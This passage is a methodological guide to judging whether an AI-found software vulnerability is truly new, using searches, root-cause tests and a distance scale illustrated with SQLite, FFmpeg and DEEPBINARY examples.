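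Searching for synonyms doesn't help if the developers barely described the fault. The message of SQLite's *Check-in [41d58a01]* (2024), the commit that fixed the SQLite bug that Big Sleep found, mentions only "a problem in the generate_series() extension" and the earlier change that introduced it. A search of commit messages for "rowid", "-1" or "overflow" would miss this commit. Searching the changed lines as well finds more fixes but also returns many irrelevant commits.

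A search by weakness class can find a bug described in completely different words, because somebody has already sorted the records into CWE entries. However, it misses silent fixes, which have no class. Two people may also classify the same fault differently, as with the two buffer overflows in the FreeBSD comparison, so the reviewer should search the broader and narrower classes too. This can return thousands of records, most of which share only a symptom with the found bug.

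### Text embeddings

Embeddings can match "sentinel" with "special value" because texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The reviewer embeds the description, compares it with embedded advisories and fix messages, and reads the closest matches.

The best recent measurement of this kind of search is *GraftyVul* (Ram, Horner and colleagues, 2026). Their system takes a real vulnerability and uses language models to build a similar one in another program, often in another programming language. They made 212 working examples and tested how often a search could match each one to its source. Some searches compared the code itself, while others compared model-written summaries of the dangerous operation, the mechanism and the feature containing the bug.

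| What the search compared | Correct source ranked first | Correct source in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, by weighted word counts | 16.0% | 46.7% |
| Summaries, by Titan embeddings | 16.0% | 41.0% |
| Summaries, by Cohere embeddings | 15.1% | 35.8% |
| Code, by Titan embeddings | 6.1% | 22.2% |
| Code, by weighted word counts | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Random choice | 0.47% | About 4.7% |

TF-IDF, a decades-old method that counts words and gives more weight to those that are rare in the collection, did at least as well on the summaries as either embedding model. Matching words was apparently enough once a language model had described all the bugs in similar terms. This suggests that a reviewer should put more effort into the descriptions than into choosing an embedding model.

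Even the best search left the correct source out of its top ten more than half the time, with only a couple of hundred candidates. A search of the CVE list would involve far more wrong candidates. The test may also overstate how well the summaries work, because GraftyVul kept an example only if a reviewing model judged that its mechanism, dangerous operation and feature matched the source, the same three things the summaries describe. Bugs that programmers introduce independently may match less closely.

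The test accepted only one correct answer, although another bug in the collection might have been just as close. People found the matching hard too. Three annotators matched 42 examples to 10 possible sources and were right 59.5% of the time, against 10% by chance. One of the annotators was from Nullify, the security company that supplied the source bugs and employs two of the researchers.

Ram and colleagues also checked how well similarity between summaries agrees with weakness class. Two bugs of the same class scored as more alike than two of different classes 76% of the time in one dataset and 71% in another, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from the similarity measure, but it fits the complaint that one class can contain very different mistakes.

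Embeddings can also fail to distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code. *VulCoCo* (2025) detects copied vulnerable code by comparing function embeddings. It reports that functions that do the same job but include the security fix can score as highly as vulnerable ones, so the tool needs a second filter to separate them. Advisories may well cause the same problem, since "checks the length" and "does not check the length" share most of their words.

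### Static-analysis queries

Static analysis tools, such as GitHub's CodeQL, examine code without running it. A reviewer can write a CodeQL query for a pattern such as "a length read from a file reaches a copy operation without a comparison". To look for known bugs, the reviewer runs the query on old versions of other programs and checks whether a later commit removed each match. If a commit repaired the fault, the bug is known even if the commit message doesn't describe it, so this method can find known bugs that a search of messages or advisories can't.

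The query will miss a bug if the tool can't follow the data from the input to the faulty operation. Some assumptions are also hard to write as a query. For example, the assumption that a number has a special meaning may be stated only in a comment, or not at all.

False alarms are common. Dong and colleagues tested Vulnhalla, which uses a language model to filter CodeQL's reports. It reported 10 real vulnerabilities and 16 false ones, and missed 59 that other tools in the comparison found. *vEcho* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own system with IRIS, which also combines a language model with CodeQL. On a set of Java programs, IRIS detected 45.83% of the known vulnerabilities, with a false-positive rate of 84.82%. The paper's system, which learns from each confirmed bug and looks for similar ones, detected 65%, with a false-positive rate of 59.78%.

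These experiments tested searches for vulnerabilities in a program, not for the nearest relative of a particular bug, so their error rates are only a rough guide. Even a carefully compiled reference set can have large gaps. Jiang and colleagues report finding 37 known vulnerabilities that the benchmark's list of 120 had left out.

### Comparison by a language model

A language model can compare two bugs directly, but comparing the found bug with every record in K would be slow and expensive. The reviewer therefore gives the model a shortlist from the other searches.

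*VulInstruct* (2025), a system that uses past vulnerabilities to help detect new ones, has a language model score each past case from 1 to 10 for relevance to a piece of code. A score of 10 requires almost identical vulnerability types, trigger conditions and code patterns. This suits the system's purpose but is a poor measure of shared root cause, because two bugs with the same faulty assumption would score lower if their code were completely different. A reviewer will learn more by asking the model to answer the four questions for each bug separately and then comparing the answers.

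This method finds matches that a reader would recognize but a search engine would miss, such as a "loop that runs once too often" and an "off-by-one error". It fails when the model invents a detail or accepts a mistaken report. Dong and colleagues warn that a report may bias the model judging it, so a person still has to check the model's answers against the code.

The model also can't choose a bug that isn't on the shortlist. In the GraftyVul test, even the best search method left the correct source out of its top ten results 53% of the time. Combining shortlists from several methods should reduce these omissions, because the methods miss different bugs.

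### INFRASCOPE searches in the opposite direction

INFRASCOPE also uses a code-independent description, but it starts from a known bug and looks for new ones. Before building it, Dong and colleagues collected 251 public vulnerabilities in software for training and running AI models. Of these, 232 had enough public detail to show what triggers the fault, and similar faults kept appearing in different projects. For instance, 9 vulnerabilities in 5 projects involved unsafe loading of model files. These groups of similar faults are broader than step 2, but they show why it is worth searching beyond the project that contains the found bug.

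In the test with 8 references and 20 target projects, 24 of INFRASCOPE's 31 candidates were real vulnerabilities. INFRASCOPE and two other tools together found 69 real vulnerabilities, so INFRASCOPE found about 35% of them. Its true share could be lower, because all three tools may have missed some. Many of the vulnerabilities INFRASCOPE missed were in files it never opened, since the team limited it to three rounds per repository. With a higher limit, it reported the missing candidates in one audio program after the eighth round, at about three times the cost.

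The bugs in LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, the earlier example of step 2, show which details the description must keep. In both, the unsafe file is an adapter, which modifies a model.

| | LLaMA-Factory, CVE-2025-53002 | ms-swift |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the input | A user who supplies the path | The same |
| Failed assumption | The file at that path is safe to load | The same |
| Missing check | A safeguard when loading the file | The same |
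| Faulty operation | `torch.load`, which can run code hidden in a file | The same |
| Route to that operation | Ordinary function calls | A command that starts the training program |

The four answers match because they don't include the route. A reviewer starting from the ms-swift flaw could use them to find CVE-2025-53002. A keyword search for `torch.load` might be enough if the older bug's advisory or fix mentions it.

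INFRASCOPE also starts with projects that do a similar job, and a reviewer can start with advisories for similar projects. The descriptions of LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift had a similarity score of 0.87, while the pairs the team compared averaged 0.74. But similarity should only set the order of the search, because a cutoff like INFRASCOPE's might rule out comparing a database engine with a video library, even though SQLite and FFmpeg both had bugs involving a special value.

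Dong and colleagues gave INFRASCOPE the reference bug in each run, so they did not test the backward search. That test would have given INFRASCOPE the ms-swift flaw and asked it to pick CVE-2025-53002 from the 251 known vulnerabilities, which is the task a reviewer faces. The experiment by Ram and colleagues is closer to that task, but it used artificial bugs. The INFRASCOPE test also does not show how well a description would find silent fixes, because all its references were public disclosures with detailed explanations.

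The results suggest that ties will be common. The team made 32 links between the 24 real findings and the reference bugs, so some findings matched more than one known bug even though there were only eight.

### The SQLite bug as an exercise

Big Sleep's SQLite bug is a useful test because its code is public and the fault is easy to describe. Someone who can run SQL queries controls the input. The code assumes that a column number always refers to an ordinary column and doesn't check for -1, a special value that stands for the row identifier. It then writes to an array at a position calculated from the column number.

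The history of the faulty function, `seriesBestIndex`, is the first place to look. Until August 2024, the function skipped every column numbered below 1, which excluded both the value column (0) and the row identifier (-1). SQLite's *Check-in [d50b784807]* (2024) replaced that test with one for column 0 alone so that the function could use conditions on the value column. After that change, the function no longer skipped the row identifier. The October fix restored the old test around the new code.

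So the code was safe before August, and there was no earlier bug in that test to match. Someone comparing the two versions could have noticed that the check was missing, but K contains known bugs, not examples of correct code. Google Project Zero says the developers fixed the bug on the day they received the report, which makes 9 October 2024 a reasonable cutoff date.

The next source is SQLite's own table of CVEs, which goes back to 2019 and was last updated on 1 August 2026. It has no entry for a row identifier or -1 used as an index, and it doesn't list Big Sleep's bug. SQLite's developers don't write the CVE records, and they warn that many are inaccurate. The table includes two CVE numbers for one fault, and six more for bugs that the developers couldn't reproduce and attribute to AI hallucinations, so those six can't serve as the nearest known bug.

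Keyword searches of SQLite's code changes find a better match. SQLite (2025) records a fix dated 15 April for a uniqueness rule that included the row identifier among its columns. The old code apparently didn't allow for the row identifier's special status, which would put the bug at step 2. But the fix came six months after Big Sleep's discovery, so the bug doesn't belong in K. The FFmpeg bug also became public too late to be included.

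The exercise found no earlier bug with the same root cause. It was limited to the CVE table and two keyword searches of code changes, and did not cover SQLite's full history, CVEs from before 2019 or other database engines.

The search found a bug at step 3. SQLite (2023) records a fix for an overflow in `generate_series`, the same extension that contains Big Sleep's bug. The nearest-known distance is therefore at most 3. The seed commit also belongs in the comparison, because SQLite lists it as the fix for a bug recorded in a ticket. That bug concerned search conditions shared by several branches of an OR, so it has a different root cause and doesn't lower the limit.

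Two leads could be worth following. The first is a comment the developers added to the SQLite header file, explaining that -1 in the column-number field means the row identifier. An older version of the file describes the field without mentioning -1, and the developers added the comment perhaps because somebody had made this mistake before. The second lead is the code for SQLite's other virtual tables, since every function that uses the field has to allow for -1. A static-analysis query could search old versions of those functions for an array index calculated from an unchecked column number.

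### How the measure changes the nearest neighbour

For the same SQLite bug, three measures give three different neighbours among the bugs in the exercise. The cutoff date changes two of these results.

| Measure | Nearest if K includes later bugs | Nearest before 9 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the fix message | A March 2025 fix for `generate_series` | The April 2023 overflow in `generate_series` |
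| Weakness class | CVE-2020-13434, which overwrites stack memory | The same |
| Root cause | The April 2025 bug involving the row identifier | None found |

The March 2025 fix has the most similar message because it mentions the same extension and the same faulty change from August 2024. But it concerns comparisons with numbers that aren't integers, which is unrelated to -1. CVE-2020-13434 is in SQLite's text-formatting function and is caused by an overflow in a calculation. Like Big Sleep's bug, it writes outside the intended part of the stack, but the code needs a different fix. Only the April 2025 bug involves a similar mistake about the row identifier.

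A reviewer should choose the measure that suits the question before searching, because someone who sees all three results first can pick whichever makes the finding look newest. Root cause is usually the best measure for a claim about novelty, since a reader who has seen a report of the same mistake knows what to look for in other programs. Weakness class is enough for counting how often a system finds each kind of bug. Text similarity is useful for finding possible duplicates among many reports.

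The reviewer can still use every search method to build the shortlist. For instance, a keyword search may find the bug with the closest root cause. The reviewer then uses the chosen measure to decide which bug on the shortlist is nearest.

Combining measures still requires the reviewer to choose how much each one counts. The vulnerability-assessment system in *ReVul-CoT* (2025) adds a score for similar code to a score for similar descriptions, with an adjustable weight. Suppose one known bug scores 0.9 for code and 0.3 for description, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. If code gets 70% of the weight, the first bug scores higher, 0.72 to 0.49. If code gets 30%, the second scores higher, 0.61 to 0.48. The reviewer should therefore record the weight before the search, along with the description of the bug, the contents of K and the cutoff date.

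## Check whether a candidate is the same bug, a relative or a coincidence

The two search passes produce a shortlist of known bugs. Each may be the found bug under another name, a relative of it, or an unrelated bug with a similar description or crash location. The reviewer runs four tests on each candidate to determine which it is.

### Four tests, in order

The first test is whether the two bugs share the earliest faulty operation, which is the first thing the program does wrong before the crash. Suppose one report describes the photo program crashing when someone opens a picture with a long title, and another describes it crashing while it builds an album index. Both crashes lead back to `read_title`, which never compares the title's stated length with the space available. This looks like one bug because the faulty operation is the same, even though the program reaches it by different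 routes.

The second test is whether one minimal fix would repair both bugs. The fix has to be minimal because a large enough change can remove unrelated bugs too. For example, deleting the caption feature would remove every bug in it. Suppose the copying routine shared by `read_title` and `read_author` receives only the text and its length. It can't check whether the text fits in the available space, so the developers would have to change the routine and every function that calls it, which isn't minimal. If the routine already received the size of the space, one check there would repair both functions, and the two bugs could reasonably count as one.

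For the third test, the reviewer takes a version of the program that crashes on the found bug's proof of concept, applies only the known bug's fix, and runs the proof of concept again. If the program still crashes, either the bugs are separate or the fix is incomplete. If it stops crashing, the fix may have repaired the found bug or only stopped the proof of concept from reaching it. Often the reviewer already knows the result, because the system found the bug in current code that includes the fix. In that case, the two bugs can be the same defect only if the fix was incomplete or a later change undid it.

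The fourth test, for bugs in different code, is whether adding the same check would fix each of them. Comparing the stated length with the available space before copying fixes both `read_title` and `read_caption`, so they share a faulty assumption. The SQLite and FFmpeg bugs both involve a special value, but they need different checks. SQLite needed to check for a special value it had received, while FFmpeg needed to stop an ordinary slice number from reaching the special value. This difference favours step 4 over step 2.

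### The CVE Program's line between one bug and two

Under the CVE Program's rules, in force since 25 August 2026, organisations that assign CVE numbers should give different numbers to "independently fixable" vulnerabilities, meaning that developers could fix either one and leave the other in place. The same test was the first counting question in MITRE's older *CVE Counting Rules*.

This gives a practical way to tell a duplicate from a variant. Developers can't repair a duplicate separately from the known bug, but they can repair a variant separately, even if both need the same kind of check, as with `read_title` and `read_author`.

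Whether there is one bug or two depends on which repairs are possible, so the number of commits is a poor guide. The developers could fix two bugs by adding both checks in one commit, or they could need several commits to repair a single bug.

The number of CVE records is a poor guide too, because the rules for doubtful cases depend on the kind of doubt. An organisation should assign one number if it is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently, but different numbers if it is unsure whether two products share the vulnerable code. When a fix is incomplete, it may give the remaining flaw a new number or keep the old one. Changes to the rules also don't apply to existing records.

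Copied code also makes it hard to infer distances from CVE numbers. The CVE rules require a single number when two products are vulnerable because they share the faulty code. One number could therefore cover both a bundled library at step 0 and a modified fork at step 1, although the FreeBSD and Kerberos bugs have separate numbers.

### Why crash sites and call stacks mislead

A call stack is the list of functions that a program was in the middle of running when it crashed, with the most recent first. It is tempting to use call stacks to identify bugs because a computer can compare them automatically. Here are three crashes in the photo program, whose copying routine is called `copy_text`:

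- Crash A, a long title in an opened picture: `copy_text`, `read_title`, `open_picture`
- Crash B, a long title in an album index: `copy_text`, `read_title`, `build_index`
- Crash C, a long author's name in an opened picture: `copy_text`, `read_author`, `open_picture`

A and B come from one defect and C from another. The number of bugs a tool reports depends on how much of the stack it compares:

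| Functions compared | Groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most recent one | A, B and C together | Two defects count as one |
| The most recent two | A and B together, C alone | Correct |
| The most recent three | A, B and C each alone | Two defects count as three |

Comparing two functions works here only by luck. If the developers put a helper function between `copy_text` and the functions that read the file, the two most recent functions would be the same in all three crashes, and the tool would merge the crashes again.

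Many fuzzing tools hash the call stack of each crash and group crashes whose hashes match. According to *GPTrace* (2025), which presents a method for grouping crashes with embeddings, even a small change to the stack changes the hash, so this approach often splits one bug into many groups. Tools also differ in how much of the stack they use. Crashwalk, for example, uses all of it, while Honggfuzz uses only some of the most recent functions.

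Even a single input can crash a program differently from one run to the next. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* labels inputs `flaky_location` if they crash the program every time but with different signatures. This often happens because a program that overwrites the wrong memory may keep running until unrelated code uses the damaged data, so the crash site depends on what was stored in that memory.

### How well a model compares causes

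Call stacks are unreliable, so matching bugs requires comparing their causes. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* uses a language model, called the judge, to do this for its benchmark, DEEPBINARY. The judge reads a report's explanation of the root cause and the crash records from four fresh runs, but not the proof of concept's source code or the log of the run that found the bug. It then identifies the faulty operation and the rule it broke. It merges two reports only if they share the earliest faulty operation, so that one minimal fix would block both.

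To test the judge, the team used 48 reproductions of ten defects patched in 2026. Even after the team removed details that shouldn't matter from the call stacks, such as functions that only report crashes, the reproductions fell into 20 groups by call stack. Seven of the ten defects had more than one stack, and one, in the file system driver `refs.sys`, had four. The judge, GPT-6 Sol, matched every reproduction correctly in all three rounds, for a score of 144 out of 144. Claude Opus 5 had the same score, as did a version of GPT-6 Sol that could also inspect the program with a disassembler.

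The judge can recognise one bug behind several different crashes. The test didn't show whether it can tell two bugs apart, because it included no distinct bugs with similar crashes. The right answer was "same bug" every time, so a judge that always gave that answer might have scored just as well.

When people reviewed the judge's decisions in the benchmark, they reversed none of its 27 merges in the comparison of models, but 7 of 70 in a second experiment with different analysis tools. They also added one merge in the first experiment and seven in the second. The result of 0 out of 27 does not rule out a 10% error rate, since a batch of 27 merges would then contain no mistakes about 6% of the time (0.9²⁷).

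If the judge wrongly merges a new bug with a known one, the new bug gets a nearest-known distance of 0. If it fails to match a duplicate to the known bug, the duplicate may look new.

The judge also depends on the report's explanation, which can be wrong even if the crash is real. To test this, the team paired 30 real crashes with false explanations, some of which blamed another defect in the same program. GPT-6 Sol rejected them in all 270 queries. The version with a disassembler accepted a false explanation five times, each time citing a real defect that wasn't the one in the report. A person could easily make the same mistake after finding a real bug nearby. However, the team wrote the false explanations itself, so they may be easier or harder to spot than the errors agents make.

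### When a fix stops the proof of concept for the wrong reason

The third test, running the proof of concept after the known fix, can make unrelated bugs look like duplicates. Suppose the photo program's developers fix a bug in the file-opening code by rejecting images with damaged headers. A proof of concept for the missing check in `read_caption` happens to use such an image, so it stops working. The check is still missing, but a reviewer who looked only at the test result would record a distance of 0.

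The DEEPBINARY team measured how often this happens. Its agents had searched a December 2025 build of Windows, and the team reran the agents' proofs of concept on the September 2026 build. It had rated 64 findings as serious because an attacker might use them to run code or gain extra privileges. Of these, 54 no longer crashed Windows. The update had repaired the reported defect in 48 cases. In the other six, or 11% of the 54, it had blocked the proof of concept elsewhere on its path without repairing the defect.

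The error can be larger for minor bugs. Of 20 findings that could do no more than crash Windows and no longer did so in September, only 10 matched a fix for the reported defect.

The same problem affects the benchmark's count of rediscovered bugs. The team reports that its agents found 58 of the 228 bugs Microsoft fixed between the two builds, but it counts a bug as found if its fix stops at least one proof of concept. Some of the 58 fixes may therefore have stopped a proof of concept for a different bug.

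A Windows update contains many changes, so the team had to match each result to a fix by hand. With open-source code, the reviewer can apply the known bug's fix alone and check whether the changed lines affect the found bug's faulty operation. Running the test in the other direction also helps. Adding the length check to `read_caption` would not stop the proof of concept for the damaged-header bug, which shows that the bugs are separate.

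A proof of concept may also fail by chance. For 62 of the benchmark's 248 unique findings, the main proof of concept crashed Windows in some but not all of its four runs. A proof of concept that works half the time has about a 6% chance (0.5⁴) of not crashing Windows in any of four runs, even though the bug is still there. The reviewer should therefore run it the same number of times on the patched and unpatched versions.

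The settings should also be the same. The team ran some tests with Driver Verifier, a Windows tool that stops a faulty driver as soon as it does something illegal. Of 262 accepted reports the team tested both ways, 5 reproduced the crash only with the tool on and 19 only with it off.

### When a patched program still crashes

A crash that persists after the known bug's fix also needs careful interpretation. In CyberGym's main task, Wang and colleagues count an agent's input as a success only if it crashes the program before the fix but not after it. In their experiments, agents produced 759 inputs that still crashed the patched program, across 60 projects.

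Such an input can mean several things:

- **The fix is incomplete.** GDAL, a library for map data, could crash on damaged JPEG images because it did not supply all the error-handling functions that another library needed. The developers repaired this in three commits. When the team tested agents against the first commit alone, they produced an input that crashed GDAL in the same place.
- **The input triggers a neighbour.** An agent working on the long-title bug might make an image whose author's name is also too long. After the fix to `read_title`, that image would still crash the photo program because of `read_author`.
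- **The input triggers an unrelated bug.** The same image might happen to contain colour data that the program can't handle.

To look for new bugs, the team ran all 759 inputs on the latest version of each program, and 35 still caused a crash. People traced the root causes and merged duplicates, leaving 9 vulnerabilities that the paper describes as previously unreported. They had been in the code for an average of at least 969 days.

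The team searched separately for incomplete fixes, using reports from sanitizers, which stop a program when it misuses memory and print the details. It compared the report for the original proof of concept on the unpatched program with the report for the agent's input on the patched one. When the two were very similar, people checked whether the crashes had the same root cause. They found 18 incomplete fixes in 15 projects.

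These two counts each differ by one from the figures in the paper's introduction, cited earlier, but the total is the same, so the team may have moved one case between the groups. One of the 18 incomplete fixes still affected the latest version of its program, so it could reasonably belong in either group.

Treating every crash on a patched program as a discovery would be misleading. Of the 759 inputs, 724 (about 95%) no longer crashed the latest version, and the other 35 came from only 9 new vulnerabilities and perhaps a few known ones.

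A crash on the latest version shows that nobody has fixed the bug, but somebody may have reported it, so the reviewer still has to search the project's bug tracker. The search for incomplete fixes started from similar crash reports, so it could have missed cases where the remaining part of the fault crashes the program somewhere else. The true number may therefore be higher than 18.

CyberGym's test for success can also give a false positive. If an agent's input triggers a bug other than the one it was given, and the patch happens to block the path to that bug, the input crashes only the unpatched version and counts as a success.

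### From test results to the working scale

The reviewer uses the first table row that fits. If the two bugs are in separate programs, the known fix often can't be applied to the found bug's program, so the reviewer skips the third test. "Any result" means the third test can't change the step, because a fix may stop a proof of concept without repairing the bug. If the reviewer can't settle one of the other tests, the entry should be a range, such as "1 or 2".

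| Same earliest faulty operation? | Would one minimal fix repair both? | Found bug's proof of concept after the known fix | Would the same added check repair each? | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops working | Not needed | 0: duplicate |
| Yes | Yes | Still works, and so does the known bug's | Not needed | 0: duplicate, because the fix failed or a later change undid it |
| Yes | Yes, if the fix were complete | Still works, but the known bug's doesn't | Not needed | 1: part of the fault that the fix left open |
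| No | No | Any result | Yes, and the faulty code has a common origin | 1: variant |
| No | No | Any result | Yes, but programmers wrote the code separately | 2: variant |
| No | No | Any result | No, but the component is the same | 3: neighbour |
| No | No | Any result | No, and only the broad weakness class is the same | 4: probably a coincidence |
| No | No | Any result | No, and nothing else matches | 5: unrelated |

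## Interpret the distance and word the claim

The tests place every shortlisted candidate at a step on the working scale. The lowest of these steps is an upper bound on the nearest-known distance, because the reviewer may have missed a closer bug. If the closest candidate is at step 2, the distance could still be 0 or 1, so the claim should read "at most 2". The distance is known exactly only if a candidate is at step 0.

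A search that finds no near match (no known bug at steps 0 to 2) is harder to interpret. There may be no near match, or the reviewer may have missed it. To judge which is more likely, the reviewer needs the search's hit rate, the share of existing near matches that it finds.

### What an empty search is worth

A reviewer can measure the hit rate with old bugs. The reviewer collects pairs of bugs that people already agree are near each other, then gives the later bug of each pair to a colleague who doesn't know which earlier bug it was paired with. The colleague searches everything that was public before the later bug. If the colleague finds the earlier bug in 30 of 40 pairs, the hit rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 86%.

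Suppose the same kind of search finds no near match for a new bug, and that before the search the reviewer thought a near match was as likely to exist as not. Out of 200 such bugs, 100 would have a near match, and the search would miss 25 of those. The other 100 would have none, so the search would find nothing for them, provided the reviewer's tests reject all false matches. Of the 125 searches that find nothing, 25, or 20%, would have missed a near match.

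The answer depends on the reviewer's starting estimate as well as on the hit rate:

| Hit rate | Chance of a near match after an empty search, if it was 10% before | If it was 50% | If it was 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 6% | 35% | 83% |
| 60% | 4% | 29% | 78% |
| 75% | 3% | 20% | 69% |
| 86% | 2% | 12% | 56% |

The 47% in the first row is the share of artificial bugs for which the best text search in the GraftyVul test put the correct source in its top ten. In the last column, a near match is still more likely than not to exist even after a good search finds none. That column could apply to a bug in heavily copied code, where the reviewer has strong reasons to expect a near match.

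The measured hit rate is probably too high, because the test uses pairs that somebody has already connected. If a language model helps with the search, its training data may also include the published connection, so pairs connected after its knowledge cutoff make a fairer test. One overall rate can also hide large differences. The colleague's 30 successes might be 18 out of 20 pairs with copied code and 12 out of 20 with independently written code. A search that finds nothing would then be better evidence against a match at step 1 than against one at step 2.

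### The size of the reference set

A larger reference set is more likely to contain a known bug near the found one, even if the system's findings are no less original. If each known bug independently has a 1% chance of being near the found bug, the chance that at least one of n known bugs is near it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for 10 known bugs, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500.

The record can vary this much within one operating system. The list of dated fixes compiled for *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, the study behind DEEPBINARY, contained 48 for the file system driver `ntfs.sys`, 8 for the network driver `tcpip.sys` and none for the licensing driver `clipsp.sys`. If each driver's fixes were its reference set, the same 1% assumption would give chances of 38%, 8% and zero. A finding in `clipsp.sys` would look new because the list contained no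 fix to compare it with.

Independence is an unrealistic assumption because bugs cluster. In DEEPBINARY, three drivers that read disk images accounted for 186 of the 248 findings. In those drivers, the models reported bugs in 33 of every 1,000 functions that at least one model inspected, compared with about 3 of every 1,000 elsewhere. The security company ZeroPath describes a smaller cluster in SQLite, where the function `fts5ChunkIterate` had a null-pointer dereference in 2019 (CVE-2019-9937) and a buffer overflow in 2026 (CVE-2026-11824).

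Known bugs also come in families, such as copies of one faulty function, so if one member is near the found bug, the others probably are too. Suppose 100 known bugs form 20 families of five, and each family has a 1% chance that all its members are near the found bug and a 99% chance that none are. Each bug still has a 1% chance of being near, but the chance of at least one near match falls from 63% to 18%. But a known bug in the same component as the found bug may have a far higher chance than 1%. The formula shows why set size matters, but we can't use it to predict how many near matches a real project should have.

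Bugs that people found in the same project are a better guide. If most of them also have near matches, a near match for an AI-found bug is not unusual.

### A test borrowed from synthetic data

Privacy researchers have a similar problem with synthetic data, which consists of artificial records from a model trained on real ones. An organisation might release synthetic patient records so that others can study a disease without seeing anyone's medical history. It needs to know whether the model has copied real patients' records.

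A common check uses the "distance to closest record". *ReMIA* (2026) defines this as the smallest distance from a given record to any record in a dataset, which is the same formula as D(b, K). A small distance isn't suspicious by itself, because real people resemble one another, so testers set aside some real records before training as a holdout set for comparison.

*The DCR Delusion* (Yao, Krčo and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the test in which the tester finds the distance from the training data within which the closest 5% of synthetic records fall, then does the same for the holdout records. The synthetic data passes if it is no closer to the training data than the holdout set is. *ReMIA* instead calculates the share of training records whose nearest synthetic record is closer than their nearest holdout record. A share significantly above 50% suggests a leak.

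The number of records also matters, because the larger of two sets tends to contain the closer record by chance. *CoRTeC* (2026) uses sets of equal size, comparing each synthetic row's distance to 6,513 training rows with its distance to 6,513 test rows.

For vulnerabilities, human finds can serve as the holdout set. Suppose a reviewer takes 40 AI finds and 40 human finds from the photo program, from the same year, and compares each with the bugs that were public when the year began. If 24 AI finds (60%) and 22 human finds (55%) have a near match, the difference could easily be chance, and near matches are common in this project. If instead only 8 human finds (20%) have a near match, the AI finds are unusually close to known bugs. The reviewer should compare these shares rather than average steps, because the working scale only ranks distances.

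The human-found and AI-found bugs should come from the same components and be of similar kinds, or the comparison may only show that people and AI systems searched different code. People also do variant analysis, so their finds show what people usually find, not what they would find without knowing any old bugs. Some of the human finders may also have used AI.

A second comparison addresses training more directly. The reviewer takes equal numbers of known bugs from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, all public before the discoveries, and notes which group contains each find's nearest known bug. If that bug is in the older group much more often for AI finds than for human finds, the model may be drawing on what it saw in training. DEEPBINARY similarly compared fixes from before and after the cutoff, but it counted only bugs that the models found again, not related bugs.

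### Why passing the test proves little

Yao and colleagues argue that the distance test is a poor guide to privacy. They generated more than 10,000 synthetic datasets in nine setups, and in seven of those, every dataset passed the test. They then ran membership inference attacks, which are used to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. In one setup where every dataset had passed, the attack did better than guessing for 200 of 1,000 records.

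The most vulnerable record examined belonged to the only person in a US census dataset whose native country was the Netherlands. When a model trained on that record, its synthetic data included the Netherlands 92% of the time. Models that hadn't trained on the record never produced that country. But the synthetic records that listed the Netherlands weren't the closest to the real record, because the distance measure weighted every feature equally and the other features outweighed the country.

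A scale for bugs can fail in the same way. Suppose a model finds a bug that is at step 4 from everything public, but its proof of concept contains the same odd test value as an old advisory. The value has little to do with the root cause, so it doesn't affect the step, but it could still be the best evidence that the model remembered the advisory. A reviewer should record matching details like this separately and shouldn't treat a large distance as proof that the model used no known bug.

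*An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) cautions that an exact match doesn't by itself establish memorization, because two people can have identical records. Likewise, two programmers can make the same mistake, and two people can independently find the same bug.

Yao and colleagues recommend using membership inference attacks instead of distances. For one type of attack, they trained 1,000 models, half with the target record and half without it. The equivalent for a vulnerability would be to train a language model with and without the old advisory and compare how often each version finds the new bug. Only the developer could do this, and retraining a large model even a few times would be very expensive.

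### Recall from training

A near match may reflect recall if the known bug was public before the model's knowledge cutoff. The match raises the probability of recall more if a finder would rarely reach a near bug without remembering a known one.

Human finds give a rough estimate of how often a model with no memory of old bugs would find one near a known bug. Suppose 55% of human finds are near a known bug. Even if recall always led to such a bug, finding one would multiply the odds of recall by at most 1/0.55, or about 1.8, so a reviewer who started at 50% could go no higher than about 65%. If only 10% of human finds were near a known bug, the odds could rise tenfold, which would take the same reviewer to 91%. People also remember old bugs, so the true rate for a model without memory may be lower and these limits higher.

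For the FreeBSD bug, this means the match with Kerberos is a good reason to investigate recall but can't settle the dispute over it.

### Difficulty and harm

A bug can be hard to find even if it closely resembles an older one, because the system still has to connect the old bug with the right function, which may be one of thousands. Checking whether other systems find the new bug under the same conditions is a more direct test of difficulty.

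DEEPBINARY has some evidence of this kind. Its models produced 110 findings that still crashed the September build of Windows. For 77 of these, another model had opened the faulty function by the same point in its budget but never reported a bug there. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, found one of the bugs after writing about 600,000 tokens (pieces of text). All six other models had opened that function within their first 58,000 tokens. A model may open a function without studying it carefully, but these bugs were evidently not obvious to every model that saw the code.

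The failure of existing tests to find a bug is weaker evidence. Google Project Zero (2024) notes that neither OSS-Fuzz nor SQLite's own tests had found the bug that Big Sleep reported. However, the faulty change was only about two months old, so the tests hadn't had long to catch it.

The cost of a successful run can also understate the effort behind a discovery. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000. The total is a better measure of effort because nobody could have known which run would succeed, although it also paid for several dozen other findings.

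Neither distance measures how much harm a bug could do. The FreeBSD bug is at step 1 from a public one, but it could give an attacker complete control of a server. The FFmpeg bug is harder to match with an older one, but Carlini and colleagues don't consider it critical and doubt that anyone could easily build a working attack from it. The SQLite bug never reached users, because the developers fixed it before it got into a release, as Willison notes in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*.

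A near match can make an attack more likely, though. Google Project Zero describes manual variant analysis as cost-effective for attackers, who can also read the fix for the earlier bug. This is a reason to patch a variant quickly, but its severity still depends on what an attacker can do with it.

### What to include in a claim

A discovery claim must include enough detail for another reviewer to repeat the comparison. The example below is the `read_caption` bug, which the system found after receiving the printing bug as its seed.

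| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Designated seed | The loop error in the printing code |
| Seed actually used | The fix for the missing length check in `read_author`, according to the log |
| Nearest known bug | The `read_author` bug, with its CVE or commit number |
| Scale | The six-step working scale, by root cause |
| Reference set and date | CVE records, the project's tracker and all public commits before 1 June |
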